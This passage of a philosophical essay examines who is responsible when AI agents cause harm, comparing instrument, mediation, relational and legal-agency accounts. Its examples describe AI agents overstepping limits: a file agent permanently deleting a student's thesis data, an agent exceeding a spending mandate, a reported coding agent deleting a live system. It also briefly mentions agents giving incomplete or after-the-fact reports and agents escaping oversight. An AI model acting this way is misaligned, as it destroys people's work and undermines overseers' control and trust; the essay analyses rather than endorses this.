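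Partners in an unequal partnership do not necessarily share responsibility. Strasser and Wilby note that when a parent and child act together, the one who makes a fatal mistake is not always morally responsible for it. That agrees with Nyholm's verdict on the bank robbery. But Strasser and Wilby also suggest that people who cannot predict a machine or react in time might deserve a smaller share of the responsibility for what they do with it. If so, someone or something else has to take the rest. They propose investigating whether the machine could carry liability insurance, but insurance, like strict liability, only settles who pays. Unless the developer was at fault, reducing the programmer's share would leave nobody responsible for part of the harm.

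## Treating the AI agent as an instrument

Köhler proposes that people use the systems they supervise as instruments. He rejects the idea that they collaborate with these systems, and thinks we can find the people responsible for what a machine does without treating them as its partners. An instrument can also be an agent. People use horses for transport, cats to control mice, and dogs to find drugs or guard property. These animals are minimal agents, but if a guard dog bites the postman, we look for a person who trained it badly or left the gate open.

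Something is an agent because of what it can do and an instrument because of how someone uses it, so the research leader's e-mail agent can be both. The guard dog comparison also fits her absence better than coupling or collaboration did, since a guard dog does much of its work while its owner is asleep. The owner does not have to watch the dog or share a plan with it, and most of his duties to other people arise before he goes to bed.

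Köhler supports the comparison with a thought experiment. Someone can reach a goal by using either a dog or a machine that behaves randomly, and each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander. He sees no moral difference between them that could affect who is responsible. The example is persuasive because it holds the risk fixed, but agency can change the risk. Unlike a falling rock, a dog that wants to get out may dig under the fence, so its owner needs a better one. People are still the ones who must take care, but agency then affects how much care they must take.

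### Duties of makers, deployers and users

Several norms already apply to people who breed, train and sell working animals. They must train the animal well enough for its job and make sure that the user can control it. If the animal is dangerous, they must reduce the danger, warn buyers and make sure users know how to handle it. Users have duties too. A police officer with an attack dog must know the risks, check that the dog's training suits the task, protect bystanders and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Anyone who breaks one of these norms is responsible if harm follows.

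Köhler applies these norms to AI in general terms. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives more practical detail in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organisations that deploy AI agents. The framework holds these organisations and the people who oversee the agents accountable for what the agents do. It also recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its task and requiring a person's approval before irreversible steps such as permanently deleting data.

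Suppose the research leader's university buys an AI agent that manages files. On Friday she tells it to free up space on her laboratory's shared drive and goes home. By Monday it has permanently deleted the measurements for a doctoral student's thesis, because nobody had opened them for two years.

| Norm | Guard dog | Developer | University | Research leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The trainer prepares it for the job | Tests the agent on files that people keep but rarely open | Tries it on copies of real laboratory folders | Uses it only for jobs the university has approved |
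| Control | The handler can call it off | Builds in approval steps and a way to stop it | Withholds permission to delete permanently | Excludes folders she knows to be important |
| Information | The seller warns the buyer | Explains how the agent decides that a file is unused | Passes the warning on and trains staff | Reads the warning and asks her students what they still need |
| Due care | The owner keeps it away from children | Does not market it for work it does badly | Keeps backups and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Does not leave it running all weekend if a mistake could be permanent |

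Responsibility depends on who failed to do their part. If the developer tested the agent only on ordinary office documents but advertised it to laboratories, the developer bears much of the blame. If the university switched on permanent deletion for everyone and kept no backups, it shares the blame. If the agent listed the student's folder and the research leader approved the list without reading it, she is at fault. All three may have failed, and one party's fault does not excuse another's.

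American law has a similar rule for human agents. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the *Restatement*, an influential summary of that law, makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A comparable rule for AI could apply to the organisations that design, deploy and supervise the system. It would cover the university's decision to buy the file agent as well as anything the research leader did on Friday.

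Köhler thinks that designers and users should meet stricter standards than people who work with animals, because they have more control over AI and can assess its risks better. The argument is more convincing for designers than for users. A handler may work with one dog for years and learn its habits, whereas the research leader cannot inspect the agent's training, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. However, software allows some precautions that animals do not. A handler cannot remove a dog's ability to bite and restore it when needed, but the university can block permanent deletion. IMDA recommends such a block over an instruction not to delete anything, because the agent might not follow the instruction.

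However, users cannot apply a list of precautions mechanically. IMDA also counts sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but approving every message would defeat the purpose of the research leader's e-mail agent. The care she owes depends, according to Köhler, on how likely and how serious the harm is, so she could let the agent confirm appointments without her approval but handle letters to her funders herself.

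### Unpredictable systems

Köhler answers the objection that nobody can foresee or control what a learning system does by distinguishing two kinds of unpredictability. Sometimes nobody can predict what a system will do at all. A chess engine plays moves no human could have predicted, but they harm nobody, so the question of responsibility does not arise. Someone who sends an armed robot into battle without any idea how it will carry out its orders is reckless and responsible for the result.

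More often, a system is reliable but nobody can rule out harm. The same is true of a well-trained attack dog, and a handler who knowingly takes the risk is often responsible when the dog hurts the wrong person. People control whether to use the system or the dog, for what purpose and with which safeguards, even if they do not control its individual steps.

The risk may also have been low, the harm limited, and everyone's precautions adequate. Köhler calls such a case an accident, and says there is no responsibility gap because nobody is responsible and nobody ought to be. Matthias accepts the same conclusion when a technician steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, but not when a learning vehicle steers itself into one. If everyone involved took the same care and the same risk in both cases, it is hard to see why someone ought to be responsible for the second loss but not the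 first.

The verdict is harder to accept when the harm is terrible. Few people would say that Sparrow's robot aircraft had an accident when it bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. Köhler can reply that even a small risk of a massacre may be too large to take, so the army that deployed the aircraft would be responsible after all. But he gives no general rule for how low a risk must be, and says working out the detailed norms will take both philosophers and computer scientists.

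Whether a risk is low also depends on who is taking it. Suppose the file agent destroys something valuable in one job out of 100,000. The research leader, who runs it once a month, can reasonably disregard that risk, and a loss would be an accident for her. But if the developer's customers run ten million jobs a year, the developer should expect about a hundred such losses, although it cannot know where they will occur. Its decision to sell the product may still be justified, as selling cars is, but the losses are a predictable result of that decision.

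### Machines as an organisation's muscles

In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues defend what Köhler takes for granted, and reserve the term "moral agent" for humans. They examine three models of human-computer interaction, by the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and conclude that only the people in them should count as moral agents. This is partly a choice of words, since Floridi and his co-author Sanders, for instance, call some machines moral agents but do not hold them responsible. They would modify, disconnect or delete a machine that misbehaved.

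Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that one might as well describe swatting a fly as holding it responsible. They restrict moral agency to people for a practical reason. Public bodies keep their staff accountable through rewards and penalties, which work because people mind losing their freedom, income or rank and cannot simply stop minding. A developer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but an operator can remove that response. If an office blames the system anyway, it creates an "ethics sink", in which the machine's supposed guilt hides that no person has taken responsibility.

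Schmitz and Bryson, however, think AI systems are more than tools. A tool has a set purpose and depends on a person to apply it to a problem, whereas AI agents are increasingly general and can call on other services without a human in between. They compare AI to the procedures and chains of command that already hold a bureaucracy together. AI supplies the organisation's "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", which turn aims into action but do not choose the aims. They agree with Köhler that all responsibility belongs to people.

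They set three conditions for using AI in public offices. Human lines of accountability must be clear and just. People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. AI must not prevent the office from carrying out the law faithfully or providing long-term stability. People can verify a system without understanding its inner workings. If it highlights the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can check its answer by reading the documents.

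The verification condition also protects users, and does so more than Köhler's list of their duties. Schmitz and Bryson hold that nobody can legitimately blame a person for outputs that no human could check. They cite Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control. An official who has to sign hundreds of automated decisions a day is in that position. On Köhler's view, using a system that nobody can check may be reckless, but the managers who bought it and set the official's workload would be the reckless ones.

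The comparison with muscles fits an AI agent that fills in forms better than one that handles a whole case. Schmitz and Bryson point out that no set of instructions covers every situation an office meets, so officials have to interpret vague rules. An AI agent that processed benefit claims on its own would have to do the same. If it decided that an unclear rule excluded part-time students, it would be making policy. Under their framework, an official would make that decision instead, so the framework restricts how offices may use AI agents and does not fit every agent an office could install.

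### Sub-goals, surprises and missing operators

An AI agent that works for days chooses many of its own sub-goals. The file agent was told to free up space, and it decided to treat unopened files as worthless. Something can choose sub-goals and still be an instrument, as a dog does when it works out how to corner an intruder. Köhler also counts the child in Nyholm's bank robbery as an instrument, even though the child has goals of its own, which leave the adult with less control than a driver has over an automated car.

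An AI agent can cause kinds of harm that a guard dog cannot. Heyneman's agent, for example, agreed to buy a sponsorship. His supplier did not have to foresee that particular deal to know that an agent negotiating by e-mail might promise money. The supplier had a duty to limit what the agent could promise, and that duty arose before the agent made any plan.

Generality is a bigger problem for this account. A trainer can prepare a dog for its intended job, but a general-purpose AI agent has no single intended job, and its developer cannot test every use. Whoever chooses the job therefore takes on part of the duty to test. In the file case, that is the university. One could also hold agents built for a specific field to a higher standard than general ones, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this could leave the specialised work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents would be less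 safe.

Harm of a kind that nobody could foresee is a different problem. *Governing AI Agents* doubts that a foreseeability test suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the rule alongside an older one that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without ordinary care. Much like Köhler, California does not treat an AI agent's autonomy as an excuse by itself.

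*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the UK's Animals Act 1971 as a stricter model for AI agents that escape control. The Act makes keepers of dangerous species strictly liable, so a user who knew that her agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable whatever she had intended. However, she may have had no way to know if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. Under the Act, the keeper of a tiger is liable even if that tiger had never hurt anyone. A legislature could similarly classify AI agents by what they can do, and treat any agent that can move large sums without approval as dangerous from the start.

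Such a law would settle who pays for an unforeseeable harm, but not who is to blame. If all the precautions were adequate, Köhler's verdict that the harm was an accident still seems right, although it disappoints people who feel that someone must be at fault. Unforeseeable harm is therefore not a counterexample to his account. Many harms that seem unforeseeable are also foreseeable in general terms. Anyone could have predicted that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted that the file agent would delete this student's measurements.

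*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises a more serious objection to the instrumental view, which is that an agent may have no operator. The paper mentions owners who die and controllers who hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. A hidden controller is still responsible, but is hard to identify. If the research leader died, her university would still have a duty to switch off her agents. IMDA advises organisations to tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A department is the safest of these because it outlives its staff.

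Someone might also release an agent onto a network where nobody could ever stop it. This would be like letting a tiger loose, and the person who did it would be responsible for the harm that followed. In this case the duty still exists, but it applies earlier, to the decision to release the agent. But suppose that the people who released the agent had good reason to think it would shut down after a month, that it kept running because of a fault nobody could have found, and that they have all since died. The agent is no longer an instrument, because no one uses it for anything, and it falls outside the supervised agency that Köhler assumes throughout his argument, because nobody can stop it.

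He could call the first harm an accident, but it would be odd to say the same of the fiftieth, when everyone knows what the agent is doing. By then people may have a duty to find a way to stop it, as a town has with a pack of wild dogs, but they would have that duty because they can help, not because they used the agent. Proposals to give such systems legal personality are partly a response to cases like this. The instrument account easily handles the much more common case of an agent that runs unattended while its owner is asleep or on holiday.

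### What a composite agent would add

Someone who regarded the research leader and the file agent as one composite agent would look to the same people when assigning responsibility for the lost measurements, since neither Hanson nor Nyholm blames a machine by itself. Köhler observes that Nyholm's five questions are the same ones we would ask about any instrument that had done harm.

A composite view may still lead investigators to look for different evidence. Yao thinks product liability works well when an AI system functions as a bounded instrument and a defect causes the harm. When a person and a system have planned together for a long time, a court also has to reconstruct how the plan developed. Suppose the research leader and the file agent had spent a week revising a list of files to delete, and the student's folder was added after the leader made an ambiguous remark. Inspecting the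 agent might reveal no defect. An instrument theorist can treat the week's exchanges as part of how the leader used the agent, but someone who sees them as joint planning is more likely to ask for a record of them. If no record exists, Yao thinks strict liability serves the victim better.

Schmitz and Bryson warn that describing work with AI as collaboration confuses officials about their own agency. An official who believes she and the system made a decision together may feel less need to check the system's output.

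The composite view is hardest to replace in a case like Riku's, because an instrument needs a moral agent to use it, and Riku is not a moral agent with respect to other people's feelings until he puts on his helmet. The research leader does not depend on the file agent in this way, since she could have asked her students on Friday which measurements they still needed.

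## Treating the AI agent as a mediator or as part of a web of relations

Köhler's account of instruments starts with a person who has a purpose and picks a tool to serve it. The philosophers Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek think this separates people from their tools too neatly. They see technology as a mediator that helps shape what people perceive, choose and even intend.

Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, gives a schema for each, in which the arrow points to what the person is attending to. The last column adds AI examples from earlier sections.

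| Relation | Schema | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment: she perceives or acts through it | (human – technology) → world | Looking through a microscope | A tool that completes lines of code as a programmer types |
| Hermeneutic: she reads it | human → (technology – world) | Reading a brain scan | A summary of the night's e-mail |
| Alterity: she deals with it as an other | human → technology (world) | Using a cash machine | An agent that discusses a plan with her |
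| Background: it is the setting for what she does | human (technology / world) | Heating | An agent that sorts her mail while she does something else |

*Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) used this approach to study a moral decision. Expectant Dutch couples could have two routine scans. The first, at about 11 weeks, estimated the risk of Down's syndrome, and the second, at 20 weeks, screened for physical defects. Abortion was legal under certain conditions until the 24th week.

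A fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on an ultrasound screen it looks as big as a newborn baby and seems to float free of its mother's body. Parents therefore tend to see it as a separate person, which may make them less willing to end the pregnancy. The scan also presents the fetus as a patient with measurable risks, which may make them more willing to do so. Either way, the parents now have a decision to make, and even refusing the scan is a decision once the hospital offers it. If the first scan suggests a raised risk, they can be certain only after a further test that causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Many couples only wanted to see their child and never chose to enter this process.

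Verbeek concludes that moral agency is distributed over people and artefacts. He rejects the philosopher Aaron Smith's view that a human "prime mover" is behind every action, even if we have trouble finding one. The scanner example does not require so strong a conclusion. The scanner changes the parents' choice, but they still make it. We can hold them and the hospital responsible for their parts without assigning any responsibility to the scanner. An AI agent can also be a mediator in this weaker sense.

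Verbeek also thinks people can be free without escaping such influences, because they can decide how to deal with them. Parents might use the scan only to work out the due date, have every test available, or refuse them all.

### How the relation changes as people do less

AI systems already influence choices much as the scanner does. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether a symptom needs medical attention. The answer affects whether she sees a doctor, waits or treats herself.

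A person's relation to an AI tool may change as she leaves more to it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes such a change in office work. A practised typist writes through the keyboard without noticing it, which is a relation of embodiment. When she dictates to an AI system that answers back, she deals with it as an other. Eventually the system may become part of the background, affecting what she does without her noticing. A programmer who moves from a suggestion tool to a coding agent, and then lets the agent run overnight, goes through roughly the same sequence. She returns to a hermeneutic relation in the morning, when she reads the agent's report.

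*Vibe-Creation* (2026) argues that none of Ihde's relations fits creative work with generative AI, because the user's intentions partly form in response to what the model produces. The objection is reasonable when a programmer did not intend a line of code until she saw it, but it matters less when the agent runs overnight and she isn't responding to anything.

The background relation does not quite fit the overnight run either. Heating affects the person in the room, whereas the research leader's e-mail agent affects other people while she walks in the mountains. She may enjoy the walk more because she believes her mail is being handled well, but nothing the agent writes that day changes what she sees or does.

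According to FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, Ihde's list mainly suits technologies that someone is using, and Verbeek has added other relations. One is immersion, in which a person's surroundings sense her and act on her. An example is a hospital bed that detects when a patient falls out, which works while the patient is asleep. But the bed acts on its user, whereas the e-mail agent working at three in the morning shapes the perceptions of its user's correspondents. The colleague who learns that his draft is not worth the user's time takes the message as evidence of what she thinks, so he is in a hermeneutic relation with a machine he may not know about.

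### Before and after an unattended run

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) calls the work between a user's instruction and the outcome she later reads a "run". Nobody was perceiving anything through the file agent during its weekend run, when it cleared the laboratory's shared drive. But it could still have influenced the research leader's choices when she gave the instruction and when she read the outcome.

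Suppose that on Friday the agent had shown her a plan to delete 4,000 "unused files". That description presents the doctoral student's measurements as rubbish, much as the scan presents the fetus as a patient. If the plan had listed the files by owner, she would have seen the student's name and might have asked him about his files. A plan also affects how much she decides. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) points out that such systems propose a division of agency, which users can accept, reject or renegotiate.

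She can prepare for this influence, as the parents in Verbeek's example can. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that its participants distinguished how much of the work an AI should do from who should have authority over important decisions. The paper suggests letting users hand over the work while setting points at which the agent needs their approval. Medsker and Virmani argue that the person approving an action needs to know why the agent proposes it, which data it used and whether the action is reversible. She also needs time to think, and the system itself must enforce her refusal.

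Monday's report also represents something she did not see. If it is as incomplete as the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the weekend may look uneventful and she may decide not to check further. Medsker and Virmani recommend records that the system makes as it acts, since an agent can invent an explanation afterwards. These records also affect what she notices, because a list of 4,000 file names could hide the student's folder as effectively as a short summary could.

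Mediation is least useful for explaining the deletion itself. An ultrasound scanner never ends a pregnancy, because the parents have to decide and a doctor has to act, but the file agent deletes the measurements without any further human decision. Its plan could have been clear, and the research leader could have approved the removal of temporary files only, but the agent could still have mistaken the measurements for temporary files. In that case, what she saw on Friday would explain why she trusted the agent but not why it made the mistake.

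Verbeek offers a possible answer. He holds that the direction of an action can lie partly in an artefact and go beyond anything its designers or users put there, which could account for what happened on Saturday night. But the agent would then be doing more than shaping human choices, and we would again have to decide whether it acted alone or as part of a composite agent.

### Agency as something people attribute

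*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) reports that critics also fault this school, which calls itself postphenomenology, for studying one person with one device and overlooking institutions and groups. The paper replies that the critics rely on too static a picture of mediation, and that recent work follows how people's relations with technology develop over time. Still, focusing on the research leader and the screen leaves out the student who lost his measurements and the university that switched on permanent deletion. Relational theories of agency include such people and organisations from the start.

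Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, treat agency as something people attribute to one another and to machines when they interact, not as a property an AI model has more or less of. Two observers may therefore disagree about whether the same system is an agent, and the answer may depend on the legal or social setting.

Their account draws on the work of N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame the agent, and whether they treat it as having a right or a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi,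 included any accountability, in the form of an expectation that agents return favours.

They suggest that people who use AI agents ask themselves whether they would blame the agent for a failure, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They thought blaming an AI model would be pointless partly because models did not keep learning. That reason is weaker for an agent that keeps notes on its user's complaints and behaves differently the next day. Yet the research leader can correct her e-mail agent by complaining to it without thinking it owes her anything.

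*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents' autonomy by the user's role, so its scale does not require agency to come in degrees. Timaite and Castelle acknowledge that similar scales are relational to the extent that they depend on how much control a person has. They object mainly to the assumption that "full autonomy" is a property a system could attain. We can count how many of an agent's actions a person approves without assuming that the agent gains agency when the person approves fewer.

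### Who gains from calling a product an agent?

Timaite and Castelle also have a political reason for rejecting talk of "increasing agency". A company that persuades the public that its product is an agent may later be able to blame the product. They warn that legal personhood for AI would make such "agency washing" easier. Air Canada tried unsuccessfully to blame its chatbot in this way.

Blame can also move from a company to one of its employees. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was asked to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. It deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this drew attention away from the system's design and from an approval rule that Amazon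 had not extended to AI agents. Refusing to call the machine an agent would not have helped the engineer, because a company can also misuse the language of tools by saying that the tool was fine and its user was careless.

On the attribution theory, agency is whatever people attribute, so if a company's agency washing convinces everyone that its product is accountable, it is hard to say what the public has got wrong. Timaite and Castelle can answer that this attribution has bad results, because people harmed by the product would have to seek redress from something that could not compensate them. This is a reason to control who may grant such a status, and they want regulators to do so through licences. California has already granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate within limits, alongside an insurance scheme. A licence has a holder, so victims would know whom to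 approach. But judging attributions by their effects on people means that attribution cannot be the only standard.

### Responsibility in the whole arrangement

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), the sociologist Kropp and the child psychiatrist Renner apply a relational view to responsibility as well as agency. Their main example is Noah, a boy whose story they base on two research projects about therapy that uses sensors.

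Noah learned to wash his hands carefully when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Two years later he could not stop, and after three more years his family found him a therapist. He then had the chance to try a wristband that measures heart rate variability and skin conductance. When his stress rose, it would give him a gentle signal so that he could use what he had learned in therapy before the urge became too strong. His therapist saw him for only 45 minutes a week, so the wristband would extend the treatment into the rest of the week.

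The case does not fit the usual contrast between people who decide and machines that follow a program. Noah's washing is close to automatic, while responding to the wristband takes effort and thought. Johnson and Verdicchio reserve intentional agency for people, and Kropp and Renner criticise them for overlooking how often people behave automatically. The wristband may also adjust its own thresholds as it collects data, in ways the therapists do not fully understand.

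Harm could result without an obvious culprit. Noah's family might notice which situations set off the wristband and start to avoid them. The therapists would regard that as a setback, because it would reinforce his anxiety and restrict his life. Yet the engineers would have built a working device, and the family would have acted out of kindness. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises in the network of people, devices and institutions, rather than belonging to separate actors, human or digital. They build on Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which counts anything that makes a difference as an actor. Unlike Hanson's combinations, their network outlasts any single deed. It also includes things like billing rules and the shortage of therapy places.

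They recognise that this could lead therapists, technicians and parents to each assume that someone else is taking responsibility. In response, they offer seven guidelines, including keeping the design open to revision, checking the data models continuously, and making sure that therapists can judge a patient's progress without the sensors. They do not claim to settle how to organise responsibility. If a poorly calibrated wristband made Noah worse, the guidelines would help us list what should have happened, but not identify who should have done each thing.

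In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano (2024) identifies a related risk in theories that treat agency solely as a property of whole systems. If we deny that the parts have any causal power, we begin to see the results of technology as events nobody can control, an attitude he calls "techno-fatalism". Kropp and Renner avoid the extreme version because they hold that people can change technology deliberately. But they need to say which people should have changed the wristband.

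### Can an AI agent ever leave the network?

On a relational view, an AI agent never acts entirely alone. Kropp and Renner point out that a robot can act only if people deploy and maintain it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise describes agentic AI as delegated human agency. In its account, an agent that escapes its test environment lengthens the delay between delegated work and human oversight but doesn't change the structure of delegation.

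This view has an advantage over Hanson's theory when the owner dies, because the network still includes the company that hosts the agent and perhaps the university that supplied it. But a refrigerator also needs people to build it and supply its electricity, so this view faces the same objection as Noller's, that it would count almost any machine, even a mousetrap, as part of a hybrid. The people in the hybrid may also change. At three in the morning, they may be data centre technicians who keep the e-mail agent running but know nothing about the research leader's mail and take no part in the replies.

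It also does not follow that the builders must answer for everything an AI agent does. Striano says that holding them responsible for all of a machine's later behaviour would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for the article he was writing. The comparison is imperfect, because Striano grew up and can answer for his own writing, while an AI agent that is not a moral agent cannot take over responsibility from its makers. But it shows that making something does not by itself make someone responsible for whatever it does.

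A relational theory therefore needs a way to distinguish a closely used tool from a system left alone. *From Assistants to Agents* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026) proposes four dimensions for this. *Behind the Paper*, by the same author, explains that the word "autonomy" can hide the most important issue, whether institutions can still organise delegation responsibly. *From Fear to Framework*, also by the same author, attaches a question to each dimension.

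| Dimension | Programmer with a tool that suggests lines | File agent over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative: who sets the action in motion? | The programmer, as she types | The research leader on Friday, then the agent for each deletion |
| Decision scope: what does someone delegate, and how much is at stake? | The wording of a line, which she can change | Which research data to destroy |
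| Oversight: who can monitor, intervene or revise? | The programmer, before she accepts the line | Nobody until Monday, when only a backup would help |
| Responsibility attribution: who remains answerable? | The programmer for what she accepts, and the developer for defects | The research leader, the university, the developer or some combination |

The answers differ a good deal, so someone who thinks both cases are hybrids can still explain why the weekend run is more dangerous. The last row is less helpful because it contains the question we wanted the theory to answer. *From Fear to Framework* presents the four dimensions as a way to clarify such questions and leaves the answers to the institutions concerned.

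The best reply is that institutions should fill in the last row before the run begins. Kropp and Renner distinguish responsibility, which is about what someone should ensure in future, from accountability, which is about who must justify what has happened. They also observe that "certain actors authorize the introduction of AI", and that none of these actors is an AI. The clinic that authorises Noah's wristband could therefore name one person to check that its settings suit children and another to watch for signs that the family is avoiding stressful situations. Either person would be accountable if Noah got worse because they neglected their task, and the clinic would be accountable if it had named nobody.

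Medsker and Virmani give developers and deployers of AI agents much the same duties as Köhler's norms would. They would also protect operators from liability for harm the operators had no means to prevent, so the research leader would be liable for the lost measurements only to the extent that she could have prevented the loss.

With this reply, a relational theory can identify who must answer for the harm. But this requires asking who had the authority to introduce the system, who had which duty and who could have prevented the harm, and Köhler would ask much the same about an instrument. The relational theory is more useful for explaining why people came to depend on the system. If Noah's therapist trusted the wristband too much, an inquiry into her duties might stop there. Kropp and Renner would also want to know whether she relied on it because there were too few therapists, since replacing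 her would not fix that shortage.

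## Treating the AI system as a separate agent

Nobody was at work the weekend the file agent deleted the doctoral student's measurements, so the simplest description is that the agent did it. This could mean three things. The file agent may be a minimal agent, which pursues goals based on how it represents its surroundings. It may deserve to count as an agent in law, so that its actions have legal effects of their own. Or it may be a moral agent, which we could rightly blame. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

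### Agents in law and agents we can blame

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or nonhuman. It sorts the eight resulting combinations by how widely people accept them.

| | Human | Nonhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | An adult who can take blame (conventional) | An AI system that can take blame (controversial) |
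| Individual, legal | An adult who signs a contract (conventional) | An animal or AI system with legal powers (controversial) |
| Collective, moral | A nation that bears guilt for atrocities (contested) | A corporation that bears moral guilt (contested) |
| Collective, legal | A people that owes reparations (contested) | A corporation that owns property and can sue (conventional) |

Corporations show that legal agency need not imply moral agency. A company can sign a contract, but philosophers still argue about whether it can be morally responsible. Manuel Velasquez, for example, thinks that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, but he accepts that a legal system may declare that we should treat a group as if it had intentions. A legislature could therefore give an AI system legal powers without first deciding whether it has a mind. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI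 system is a moral agent but wants to keep the question of legal agency open.

Fourie also separates legal agency from legal personhood. A legal person can hold rights or duties, while a legal agent can create, change or end them through its actions. A newborn baby, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes how the law could similarly introduce AI systems in stages, treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual.

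However, corporations are a weaker precedent for an AI agent that works alone, because people run them. Directors read the complaints, decide what to do and may go to prison. Animals are older candidates for individual, nonhuman legal agency, but the law has usually denied it to them because they cannot bear duties or pursue a claim. Fourie acknowledges that calling an AI system a legal agent would be easier than deciding what duties and rights it should have and how to penalise it. He would make the system a legal agent while still holding its developers, owners and deployers responsible.

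A composite agent fits awkwardly into this scheme. Fourie counts only individual people and groups of people as human, so the research leader and her file agent would together form a nonhuman collective, like a corporation. Unlike a corporation, though, the pair has no registered name, property or rules for making decisions. The student could sue the research leader or the university, but not the pair.

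### Acting without understanding

Fourie's table has no separate place for minimal agency, since a system can have it without any legal or moral standing. Minimal agency is also the easiest kind to establish. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a cluster of seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, estimates the value of its options, chooses among them, plans, learns when the results surprise it, and does all this more or less independently.

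Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. The file agent surveys a shared drive, plans what to remove and carries out the plan, so it ranks well above both.

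Being a minimal agent does not by itself make the file agent separate from the research leader. Chai and Railton point out that a system made up of agents can itself be an agent, as an organised group is. A defender of composite agency can therefore accept that the file agent is a minimal agent and still regard it as part of a larger one.

Luciano Floridi separates acting from thinking more sharply. On what he calls the standard view, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its intentional actions. He prefers a view in which agency begins with interaction and, in its more advanced forms, includes autonomy and adaptability. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models work statistically on the form of a text to achieve what people achieve by understanding its meaning. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College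 of Law's summary of one of his talks, calls this a "decoupling of successful agency from intelligence". According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he has since proposed the term "Artificial Agency" for a kind of agency that differs from biological purpose, mechanical determinism and human intention.

Floridi's argument is useful even if one doubts that language models understand nothing. If a system can complete a long task without understanding what is at stake, its success is not evidence of understanding. The file agent might work competently for a week without grasping what three years of measurements mean to a student. Long unattended runs are good evidence of minimal agency, but we can learn little from them about whether we could blame the system.

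Wong (2025) objects that much of this literature, including Floridi's paper, assumes that artificial systems can act and never asks how that is possible. Someone who holds the standard view might say that the file agent did nothing and that the deletion just happened. We would still have to find out who should be held accountable for it.

### Acting for a principal

Under the common law of agency, a principal gives a separate agent a task and some authority, and what the agent does within that authority counts as the principal's act. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes this body of law as a valuable framework for analysing AI agents.

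Suppose the research leader allows her e-mail agent to order up to $500 of laboratory supplies. One night a supplier offers a large discount, and the agent orders a $9,000 freezer.

| Question | Composite agent | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the freezer? | The research leader and her e-mail agent, as one party | The e-mail agent, on behalf of the research leader |
| What went wrong? | The party broke its own spending rule | The e-mail agent exceeded its mandate |
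| When must she pay? | Whenever she is part of the unit that placed the order | When she gave the e-mail agent authority, or led the supplier to think she had |
| What did she owe beforehand? | The theory needs a further rule to say | A careful choice of agent and clear instructions |

If the research leader and the e-mail agent were one agent, the purchase would resemble an impulsive one. Even someone who breaks her own resolution does not exceed an authority that she gave herself. Delegation involves two parties, so we can compare what the research leader allowed with what the e-mail agent did. This matters to her because having a representative who ignored her is different from making a bad decision herself.

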